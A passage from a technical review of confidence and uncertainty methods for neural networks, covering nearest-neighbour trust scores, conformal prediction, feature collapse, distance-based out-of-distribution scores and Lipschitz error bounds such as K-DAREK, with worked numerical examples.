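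Neighbours' labels are informative when inputs close to one another have similar label probabilities. A neighbour's label is then almost a second draw from the input's own label distribution. Suppose class A has a probability of 0.9 at some input and class B has 0.1. Copying the label of a very close neighbour is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. The best possible error rate is 0.10, achieved by always predicting A. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough data, the error rate of copying the nearest neighbour's label is at most twice the best achievable. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, give a more general condition, that few inputs lie near the boundary between classes. They note that this is difficult to verify on a real dataset, and that a poor choice of distance can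 make prediction impossible.

Even where the condition holds, neighbours' labels may not improve a confidence score. The network has already learned from the same labels, so they help only where the logits have lost some of the information.

### A ratio of two distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares two distances:

trust score = b / a

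As before, a is the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b is the distance to the nearest example of any other class. If a is 2 and b is 6, the trust score is b/a, or 3. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. An IK verdict from one layer with a fixed radius implies a score above 1, but the trust score doesn't require a radius.

Before measuring distances, Jiang and colleagues remove outliers from each class. For every example, they find how large a ball around it must be to contain ten examples of its own class, and they drop the examples with the largest balls. As a small illustration, suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and class B has examples at 8, 9 and 10 and a stray one at 3. For an input at 2.5 with predicted class A, the nearest A and the nearest B are both 0.5 away, so the score is 1. Without the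 stray example, the nearest B is 5.5 away and the score is 11. The filter reduces the effect of an isolated wrong label, though it would also remove a rare but genuine kind of B.

The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the distances. An input with a = 20 and b = 60 also has a score of 3, even if ordinary inputs have neighbours within a distance of 2. If an input is very far from all the training data, a and b are nearly equal and the score is close to 1, as it is for an input halfway between two classes. A score near 1 can therefore mean that the input is ambiguous or that it is unlike the training data.

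Shahbazi and Asudeh score distant neighbours and mixed labels separately, then combine the scores into two measures of distrust. The weak measure is the probability that at least one problem is present, and the strong measure is the probability that both are. If the probabilities are 0.9 for distance and 0.1 for mixed labels, and the two problems are treated as independent, weak distrust is 0.91 and strong distrust is 0.09. The weak measure is the safer warning because it stays high for an unfamiliar input whose distant neighbours agree.

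Jiang and colleagues support the trust score with a theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class at every input. They assume that if an input is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by some factor, the closer class is more probable. If the factor is 1.25, for example, then with unlimited data a score above 1.25 implies that the prediction agrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a score below 0.8 implies that it doesn't.

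Most of the result follows from the assumption, which already states that closeness indicates the class. The rest depends on showing that the training examples reveal where the dense regions are, which can take a lot of data. One term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Halving that term takes 4ᵈ times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for d = 5 and a million for d = 10. A prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can also still be wrong. If the most probable class has a probability of 0.55, even that classifier is wrong 45% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, but not misclassifications in general.

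The 2018 experiments by Jiang and colleagues match this dependence on dimension. On five small tabular datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions by neural networks, random forests and logistic regression more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the score brought little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. Measuring distances in a different layer made little difference there. One likely reason is that the last layers of an accurate network already contain most of the information the neighbours' labels could add, and the softmax confidence is computed from the same activations.

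### From neighbour counts to conformal prediction

A ratio of distances or a count of neighbours does not correspond to a fixed error rate. Conformal prediction addresses this by returning a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It requires a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse a label fits an input, and a calibration set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on.

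*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) computes a nonconformity score from the labels of nearby training examples. At each layer of the network, the method finds the k training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the input. The nonconformity of a candidate label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label.

Suppose a network has two layers and k is 10, so an input has 20 neighbours, of which 15 have label A, four have B and one has C. Let the calibration set contain 19 examples. The nonconformity scores of their true labels are 0 (six times), 1 (three times), 2 (twice), 3 (twice), 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 17. The p-value of a candidate label measures how unusual its score would be if the label were true:

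p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration examples)

| Candidate label | Disagreeing neighbours | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 19 | 0 | 0.05 |

For 90% coverage, the prediction set contains every label with a p-value above 0.10, so the set is {A}. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is 0.05 and the set is {A, B}.

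The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Put the new input, with its true label, together with the 19 calibration examples. If all orders of these 20 examples are equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The true label drops out of the 90% set only if its score is one of the two highest, which has a probability of at most 2/20. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

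P(the prediction set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The argument requires only that the examples be exchangeable, which means that all orders of them are equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this requirement. The argument assumes nothing about the network or the distance, so even if neighbours' labels were useless, the sets would still reach the promised coverage, though they would be large. A change in the inputs after deployment, which many people want to be warned about, usually violates exchangeability, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

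### Coverage on average and coverage for one input

The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. If 80% of the inputs are easy and the method always covers their true labels, but it covers only half of the rest, total coverage is 90%. A user with a hard input would be wrong to take 90% as the chance that the method covers its true label, because the chance for hard inputs is 50%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) examines whether one can do better without assumptions about the distribution. An earlier result shows that no method can usefully guarantee coverage at every individual input when inputs vary continuously. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every input x, whatever the distribution. The guarantee would also apply to an altered distribution, identical to the real one except that the label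 is always C in a tiny region around x. If the region is small enough, the available data will almost certainly include no example from it, so the method receives the same data under both distributions and has to return the same set. That set must therefore contain C at least 90% of the time. The same holds for every other label, so the method has to include nearly all labels at nearly every input.

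Requiring coverage for groups of inputs, rather than for every individual input, helps little. Suppose a method must reach 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. A simple solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because the remaining 0.5% of inputs could make up at most a tenth of any such group. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better. A method can guarantee coverage for a few groups named in advance if each has enough calibration examples. A finer guarantee requires an assumption about how labels vary between inputs.

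If someone accepts only single-label predictions, those predictions can be correct less often than the method's coverage rate. Suppose a two-class method has 90% coverage and returns one label for 60% of inputs and both labels for the rest. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors, 10% of all inputs, fall on the single-label sets. Only 50 out of every 60 single-label predictions are therefore correct, or 83%.

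### What Deep k-Nearest Neighbors measures

Papernot and McDaniel replace the network's own answer with the label that has the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's "credibility", and one minus the second-highest p-value is its "confidence". In the example, the prediction is A, with a credibility of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.90. (They leave out the added ones in the p-value formula, which hardly matters with their calibration sets of 750 or more examples.)

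With k = 75, the method's answers were about as accurate as the original network's on all three tasks: 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Credibility was below 10% for rotated or otherwise transformed images and for images from unknown classes, while softmax confidence on them was between 20% and 50%.

Papernot and McDaniel also checked whether credibility matches accuracy, as a calibrated confidence should. But credibility is a p-value, and a p-value need not match accuracy. Under exchangeability, the true label's p-value is at most 0.3 for up to 30% of ordinary inputs, however accurate the classifier is. A credibility of 0.3 therefore means that the neighbours support the label less than they do for most calibration examples, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right.

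An ambiguous input can also have low credibility, even if it lies in the middle of the training region. If the 20 neighbours in the example split evenly between A and B, both labels have a nonconformity of 10 and a p-value of 0.15. As with any k-nearest rule, an input far from all the data can still get a good score if its nearest neighbours share a label. The good results on unfamiliar images show that their neighbours usually disagreed in these tests, but that may not happen with other data.

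### Attacks that take the neighbours into account

Papernot and McDaniel intended the method partly as a defence against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. They argue that when a network misclassifies an input, one of its layers must have moved the input from the correct class towards the wrong one, so the neighbours' labels should change between the lower and higher layers. This assumes that the input starts among neighbours of the correct class, but the training pictures closest to a picture of a panda, pixel by pixel, can show something else.

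In their tests, images made with existing attack algorithms had low credibility. They also tried attacks adapted to the method and reported that these often had to change what the image showed. But in 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner designed attacks against nearest-neighbour classifiers that weakened Deep k-Nearest Neighbors more than earlier attacks had. Such a check may still be worthwhile if it forces an attacker to make larger changes.

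### Neighbours' labels inside the softmax formula

The most direct way to add neighbours' labels to a confidence score is to put them into the softmax formula. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this with three quantities:

- Similarity, q, is the length of an unbroken run of matching neighbours. Starting with the nearest training example, one counts how many in a row have the predicted label and were themselves classified correctly by the network.
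- Distance, d, runs from 1 for an input identical to a training example to 0 for one farther from the training data than any calibration example. In between, it is the share of calibration examples whose nearest training example is farther away. The method calculates this share for each class and uses the smallest.
- Magnitude is the logit z of each class.

The probability of class i is

pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d·zⱼ)

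For two classes with logits 2 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 0.88. The new formula gives different values depending on the neighbours:

| Matching neighbours in a row, q | Closeness, d | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The formula is equivalent to multiplying the logits by d · ln(2 + q) and then applying the ordinary softmax, so it is a form of temperature scaling in which every input has its own temperature. The neighbours can raise or lower confidence in the network's answer but can't change the answer. Confidence can also stay high without their support if the gap between logits is large. With q = 0, d = 1 and logits of 10 and 0, the predicted class still has a probability of 0.999, even if every neighbour has the other label.

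A separate selection rule prevents the method from accepting such cases. It first reduces q if the new probability p of the predicted class is low:

q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p)

The rule then accepts the prediction only if q′ reaches a minimum and p reaches a threshold for the predicted class. If q = 0, q′ is also 0 and the rule rejects the prediction. If q = 98, q′ is 98 when p is 0.9999 but only about 40 when p is 0.80. In one of Schmaltz's experiments the minimum was 52.2, so the rule would accept the prediction with p = 0.9999 and reject the one with p = 0.80.

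To find the thresholds for a target of 95%, the method raises the minimum q′ step by step on the calibration set. At each step, it keeps only the examples that reach the minimum. For each true class, it then finds the probability level that 95% of the remaining examples reach. It stops when this level is at least 0.95 for every class. If that never happens, it rejects all predictions, which means the model or the data are too weak for the target.

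These are conformal thresholds for each class, but they don't have an exact guarantee. Schmaltz says the search finds a region where the necessary conditions hold approximately. The method also uses the same calibration set to choose the final network, which may make that set's scores look better than those of new inputs.

The unbroken run is as sensitive to a single mismatch as an IK verdict. In a region where a random 1% of the training examples don't match, requiring a run of at least 52.2 would reject about 41% of inputs.

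### Results on sentiment and fact-checking

Schmaltz, who ran the experiments below, works at Reexpress AI, which publishes the software. The experiments use two language models, both now more than two years old: Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion. The models' weights stayed fixed. A small trained network, the adaptor, took their last hidden layer as input and produced the logits and a representation of 1,000 numbers used to find neighbours.

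One adaptor learned from film reviews to tell positive texts from negative ones. Schmaltz tested it on 1,583 further reviews and 4,750 social media posts. Another adaptor learned to tell true statements from false ones. Its training statements came from templates, but a language model wrote the 245 test statements. The target was 95% accuracy among accepted predictions. For conformal prediction, a prediction counted as accepted if its prediction set contained exactly one label. For Phi-3.5-mini, each cell shows the acceptance rate, followed by the accuracy of accepted predictions.

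| Method | Film reviews | Social media posts | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, softmax | 98%, 93% | 96%, 78% | 97%, 84% |
| Language model, temperature scaling | 90%, 95% | 79%, 84% | 76%, 88% |
| Ordinary adaptor, softmax | 84%, 99% | 9%, 85% | 41%, 87% |
| Ordinary adaptor, conformal sets | 90%, 98% | 32%, 68% | 52%, 79% |
| Bayesian last layers | 82%, 99% | 7%, 94% | 38%, 88% |
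| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude with selection rule | 68%, 99% | 1%, 100% | 12%, 100% |

On familiar reviews, every method with an added trained network exceeded the target, and the new method accepted the fewest predictions. On the other two tests, only the new method reached 95%. Only 68% of the conformal sets' single-label predictions on social media posts were right, which shows what can happen when exchangeability fails.

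The new method achieved its accuracy on shifted data mainly by rejecting almost everything. It accepted roughly 50 of the 4,750 posts. Its network had classified 88% of all the posts correctly before filtering, so the method rejected more than 4,000 correct predictions. The ordinary adaptor classified only 59% of the posts correctly without a filter, so part of the contrast in the table comes from how the networks trained rather than how well the methods select predictions.

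In the fact-checking test, the method accepted the network's predictions for about 29 statements. All of these predictions were correct, but 29 correct predictions out of 29 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The accepted predictions were all for true statements, so the method is of little use to someone trying to find false ones.

The results for Mixtral are less favourable. On the fact-checking task, the search found no thresholds that met the 95% target, so the method rejected everything. With a 94% target, it accepted 19% of the statements and was right about 96% of them, but about only 80% of the ten or so it labelled false. On social media posts, it accepted about 2% with 95% accuracy, while the Bayesian last layers accepted 12% with 96% accuracy. Schmaltz judges methods by their accuracy within each class as well as overall, and the Bayesian method failed by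 that standard because only 79% of the accepted posts it labelled negative were negative.

As a more extreme test, Schmaltz shuffled the words of each film review. Phi's plain softmax still accepted 95% of the shuffled reviews, with 60% accuracy. The new method accepted fewer than 1% of them with Phi and none with Mixtral.

The experiments also include a version without the neighbours' labels, which multiplies the logits by d alone. All the following figures are for Phi's specially trained adaptor on film reviews, with a simple threshold of 0.95 instead of the selection rule:

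| Score | Acceptance rate | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Logits only (softmax) | 96% | 97% |
| Logits and distance | 54% | 99% |
| Logits, distance and neighbours' labels | 81% | 99% |

Distance made the filter much stricter, and the labels let it accept many more predictions with no visible loss of accuracy. This is the clearest evidence here that agreeing labels help to pick out reliable predictions, but it isn't conclusive, because replacing 2 + q with the same large number for every input would also raise all the probabilities and let more of them pass the threshold. Separating the two effects would require comparing accuracy at equal acceptance rates or using a ranking measure such as AUROC.

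Like the epistemic classifier, the method must keep a representation of every training example after deployment. This lets users add labelled examples without retraining the network. Adding them changes q and d but not the predicted classes. Users can also add examples that belong to none of the known classes. The network can never predict their labels correctly, so such an example ends the run of matches for any input near it and lowers the network's confidence there. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025), an earlier paper that introduced the formula, Schmaltz mentions that the stored examples also helped to uncover labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of test questions for language models.

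## How can closeness to the training data be measured inside a network?

Any method that looks for nearby training examples needs a good measure of distance, and distance between pixels is a poor one. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is moved sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The two pictures look the same, but the pixel distance between them is the largest possible. A plain mid-grey picture is only half as far from the original. Distance between hidden-layer activations usually works better, but a network is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may discard everything else about an input, including whatever would show that the input is new.

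### How a new input lands on a familiar one

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the training examples of class A lie near (−2, 0) and those of class B near (2, 0). The first coordinate is enough to separate the classes, so a network may learn the single feature h = x₁. The input (2, 10) is about 10 units from the nearest training examples, but its feature is 2, in the middle of class B. Any score computed from h alone will therefore be the same for (2, 10) as for (2, 0), a typical B input, whatever the radius or number of neighbours. When a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same internal representation like this, it is called feature collapse.

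Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced the effect with two clouds of points in a plane. Their network squeezed the plane almost onto a line and mapped a point from an empty region onto the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the effect in photographs. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a standard distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

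### Distances and densities

Several methods score an input by its distance from the training data, or by how dense the data are around it, without using the neighbours' labels. They usually work with h(x), the activations of the last hidden layer.

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class centre in units of the data's own spread:

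M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how representations vary around their class averages. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) also uses one centre per class, but learns the centres during training and takes the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a separate normal distribution to each class, so that one class can be more spread out than another, and uses the resulting density to measure closeness.

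These three scores all assume that each class forms a single cloud. If class B's representations form two tight clusters, at −3 and 3, their average is 0. An input at 0 then gets the best possible score, although no training example lies near it. Sun and colleagues proposed a score in 2022 that avoids this assumption, the k-th-neighbour distance, which is the distance from an input's representation, scaled to unit length, to the k-th closest training example. The epistemic classifier's fixed-radius rule uses the same test with k = 1, apart from the scaling, to check for an empty support.

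Other methods replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples' representations. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a single training example at distance d, a common version has the variance

1 − exp(−d²) / 1.1

The variance is 0.09 at the training example, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly the prior variance of 1 at a distance of 3.

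The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so practical methods approximate it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), summarises the training set with a few learned points. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the network ran only 3% slower than one with a softmax layer.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) instead uses a fixed number of random features, which turns the last layer into a linear model with finitely many weights. Training examples from any region help determine those weights, so with enough data the model's uncertainty becomes low even in regions without data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this with one-dimensional data that had a gap in the middle. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million it was as low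 there as next to the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap stayed high in both cases.

### Keeping distances intact

None of these scores can undo feature collapse, so DUQ, DDU, SNGP and DUE also constrain the representation during training. They aim for a bi-Lipschitz mapping, one that neither shrinks nor stretches distances too much:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents collapse. With a = 0.1, the representations of (2, 10) and (2, 0) would have to be at least 1 unit apart. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation.

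DUQ adds a penalty to the loss when the gradient with respect to the input is too large or too small. The penalty is slow to compute, and how well it works depends on the weight it is given. The other three methods use spectral normalisation, which finds the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any distance and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit.

Spectral normalisation alone only enforces the upper limit. A matrix that keeps x₁ and deletes x₂ never stretches a distance, so it satisfies this limit but still causes collapse. The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + r(x). If r stretches distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by something between 1 − c and 1 + c. For c = 0.9, the range is 0.1 to 1.9. After ten such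 layers, the guaranteed minimum is only a ten-billionth of the original distance, so the guarantee means little for a deep network and the case for the constraint has to come from experiments.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two older ways of putting a Gaussian process on a network's features. Each row gives the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
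|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN (the basis of DUE) | 0.876 | 0.958 |

The improvement is large, but the constrained networks also had a different, more accurate architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of it. Another explanation for the poor results in the middle column is that these methods' training objective rewards collapse. This objective includes a penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity s and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − s². It falls from 1.21 to 0.21 as s rises from 0 to 1, so moving the two representations together lowers the loss.

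The constraint also has a drawback that better engineering won't remove. The distance ‖x − x′‖ on both sides of the inequality is measured between pixels, and hidden layers are supposed to improve on pixel distance. A network that strictly obeyed the constraint would have to keep the two striped pictures far apart. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that a suitable distance is difficult to choose for such data. They describe alternatives that preserve information without prescribing a distance, such as training the network to rebuild the input from its hidden activations. But these methods may retain details that have nothing to do with novelty.

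### Detecting a change without predicting errors

Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top tier for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, although each needs only a single pass through one network. Postels and colleagues asked whether such scores also indicate the network's accuracy as conditions gradually worsen. They call this property calibration, using the term more broadly than for the match between confidence and accuracy.

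A distance score can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at finding a network's errors, because detecting unfamiliar inputs requires no information about the network that classifies them. Suppose brightening one picture moves its representation by 5 units but leaves the prediction correct, while slightly blurring another moves its representation by 1 unit and makes the prediction wrong. The score correctly ranks the brightened picture as less familiar, but anyone using it to find errors would set aside that picture instead of the blurred one.

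Postels and colleagues tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and a method based on reconstructing the input, and compared them with dropout and deep ensembles. They tested classification on gradually corrupted images, and pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes on corrupted photographs and under changed conditions in a driving simulator. The single-pass methods worked on these larger tasks and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under both artificial and more realistic changes. Some of the constraints on the representation were only weakly related to performance on either task. A good AUROC for house numbers is therefore poor evidence that a distance score can identify wrong predictions.

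### Unusual is not the same as foreign

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores will reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, because an unusual representation doesn't always mean that an input came from a different distribution. A rare breed of dog might have an unusual representation even if it comes from the training distribution. Inputs from a different distribution can also have ordinary representations, like the dogs whose representations were among those of cats.

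Li and colleagues traced the errors of the Mahalanobis score to two main causes. One is that the features sometimes don't contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which no real detector can do, and it still confused some of them. With a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs was still below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. Earlier layers might also retain information that the last hidden layer has lost, which is one reason to check several layers.

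The other cause is irrelevant features. For example, a network might have 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and an unfamiliar input might be unusual in only one of them, by 4 standard deviations. A Mahalanobis score computed from that feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.99. With all 512 features, the AUROC falls to about 0.64, because random variation in the other 511 hides most of the difference.

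In tests with four ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse for images of textures and of plants and animals.

Even a perfect model of the training data may not give the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a variance of 1. A score based on the true density of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.86. Rating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, although it corresponds to an absurd model of the familiar data. Separating the two groups depends on the ratio of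 their densities, and the training data determine only the density of the familiar inputs.

The example also shows why people use the density anyway. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the one-sided score would drop to 0.08, while the density would still give 0.86. Someone who doesn't know which side unfamiliar inputs will fall on has good reason to accept the density's lower figure in the original case.

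Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty. They say that with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses to a single network and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a three-class network, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. This supports the claim for models whose weights are eventually determined by the training data, but the claim doesn't hold for all models. For example, the weights attached to the black corners of digit images keep their prior spread however many digits the network is trained on.

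How much the critique matters depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction doesn't need to know which distribution the input came from. A warning about a rare breed of dog is a false alarm in Li and colleagues' terms, but it may be useful if the training data contained only a few such dogs. A noisy picture comes from a different distribution, but it needs no warning if the network classifies it correctly. Li and colleagues say that in many applications it is better to handle such changes than to flag them. Missed cases are a more serious problem. When a dog has the representation of a cat, the network classifies it as a cat and the distance score gives no warning, whether the score is meant to detect a different distribution or an untrustworthy prediction.

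### How wrong could the network be?

One can avoid the question of where an input came from by asking how large the network's error could be there. This requires an assumption about how quickly the right answer can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Let f be the true function, g the network, and L_f and L_g their constants. For an input x at distance d from the nearest training example z, the triangle inequality gives

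|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − g(z)| + |g(z) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_g) · d

where e is the network's error at z. With an error of 0.1, a distance of 0.2 and constants of 2 and 3, the error at x is at most 0.1 + 5 · 0.2 = 1.1. The error actually reaches this value if the network starts 0.1 too low and then falls at a rate of 3 while the true function rises at a rate of 2.

The bound requires no probabilities, no second network and no assumption about where x came from. It is meant for numerical outputs. A class label jumps at the boundary between classes, so no finite constant can limit how fast it changes. The bound could still apply to class probabilities that change gradually.

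Multiplying the layers' stretch factors gives an upper limit on the network's constant, but the true function's constant is unknown. It can be estimated from the steepest slope between any two training examples. If the data has no noise, that slope can never exceed the true constant, so the estimate may be too low, which would make the bound too small. If the true constant in the example were 10 instead of 2, the error could reach 2.7.

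### K-DAREK

In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026), Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh try to tighten such bounds by changing the network. Their method, K-DAREK, passes each input coordinate through its own small, spectrally normalised network and adds up the results to form a set of features. Splines, curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, then turn the features into the output. The knots come from training examples, so the network's error at each of them is known.

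Splines help because their error between knots has a well-known limit. If a curve's second derivative never exceeds 10 and straight lines join its values at knots 1 unit apart, the lines are off by at most 1.25. Halving the spacing cuts this to 0.31. K-DAREK's total bound is

spline error + L_s · L_m · Σᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|

where L_s and L_m are the constants assigned to the splines and the small networks, and tᵢ is the value closest to xᵢ among the knots' i-th coordinates. The spline error includes the errors already observed at the knots.

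Each tᵢ may come from a different training example, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the knots are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network has learned to output x₁, and the true function is x₁ + ½|x₁ − x₂|. The two agree at both knots. At (1, 0), both coordinates match a knot and the feature equals the one at (1, 1), so the error bound is 0, but the network outputs 1 and the true value is 1.5. The simple triangle bound is about 2.6 here, so it holds. K-DAREK's formula therefore needs a correct Lipschitz constant for the true function and also assumes that this function has the same two-stage structure as the network, with errors in each stage that stay within the limits assigned to it. The failure is again due to feature collapse, since the network discards x₂ and spectral normalisation doesn't prevent this.

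Ataei and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 samples of the function cos(x), giving each neural network about 200 trainable parameters. A violation means the true value lies outside the stated bound, which is three standard deviations for the probabilistic methods.

| Method | Mean squared error | Violations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-DAREK | 0.001 | 0% | 2.07 |
| DUE | 0.036 | 0% | 1.52 |
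| SNGP | 0.019 | 3.7% | 0.41 |
| Ensemble of three spline networks | 0.099 | 2.8% | 0.89 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.002 | 36.4% | 0.02 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0% | 0.23 |

K-DAREK made the most accurate predictions and had no violations, but its bound was too wide to be very useful. The cosine stays between −1 and 1, so a rule that always predicts 0 and allows an error of 1 would also have no violations, with a bound half as wide as K-DAREK's. The approximate Gaussian process also had no violations, and its bound was one-ninth as wide as K-DAREK's.

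On six real datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and house prices, K-DAREK had no violations on five and 0.75% on the sixth. The rates were 4% to 21% for an ensemble of five spline networks, 24% to 52% for DUE and 1% to 65% for SNGP. The comparison with SNGP is weak evidence because SNGP's error was about as large as the error from always predicting the average, which suggests that its training failed. An exact Gaussian process had fewer than 2% violations on every dataset and predicted more accurately than the two-layer K-DAREK on all six. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that a low violation rate doesn't show that a bound is tight, and give no average bounds for these datasets.

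They also tested regions without data, using a true function with a bump 10 units high in the middle and leaving the central part of the bump out of the training set. Over five versions of the task, the true value in the gap fell outside SNGP's bounds in 64% to 79% of cases and outside DUE's in 54% to 98%. DUE did much better in van Amersfoort and colleagues' gap. K-DAREK had no violations, with average bounds between 7 and 37. The Gaussian process had none in four versions and 7.5% in the fifth, with average bounds between 0.6 and 2.5.

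K-DAREK succeeded in this test partly because of the shape of the bump. The steepest slope, about 3.0, lies inside the gap, but the slope at the edge, where there are training examples, is already 2.4, so the data provided some indication of a suitable constant. If the bump were instead a narrow spike entirely inside the gap, the training data would not reflect it, and a constant estimated from those data could be far too small.

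Ataei and colleagues measured what happens then by deliberately lowering the constant for noisy samples of 10 cos(x):

| Share of the estimated constant | Violations | Average bound | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

They attribute the 1.5% in the first row to the added noise. The prediction error hardly changes, so ordinary test accuracy does not show that the constant is wrong. A smaller constant also makes the bound look more precise while making it less reliable.

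A bound that grows with distance can still have such failures. In a task that involved locating faces in photographs, Ataei and colleagues checked how often uncertainty increased as an input moved away from the nearest reference point. When each image was represented by 100 numbers taken directly from its pixels, uncertainty increased for about 95% of inputs with K-DAREK and 43% to 56% with the ensembles. DUE reached 100%, yet its bounds were often much too narrow on the six real datasets. Distance can rank inputs sensibly by risk, but using it to bound the error requires a limit on how fast the true output can change, which the training examples alone can't guarantee.

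## When do disagreement and support give different verdicts?

A prediction can fail both the disagreement test and the support test for different reasons, or pass one and fail the other. These differences arise because the methods use different evidence. In the table, the Gaussian process stands for methods that measure closeness to the training data without using the neighbours' labels.

| | Deep ensemble | Bayesian approximation | Gaussian process on learned features | Support-based justification |
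|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Agreement among networks from different seeds | Agreement among networks that are probable under the posterior | Closeness to the training inputs | Labels of nearby training examples |
| What must hold | Different seeds give different functions wherever the data leave the answer open | The prior includes the right possibilities, and the approximation keeps them | Distance between features reflects how much the answer can change | Examples that are close in the chosen layers tend to share a label |
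| Far from the data | Disagreement only if the members extrapolate differently | Depends on the prior and the approximation | Variance close to its prior value | IDK with a fixed radius, any verdict with k nearest neighbours |
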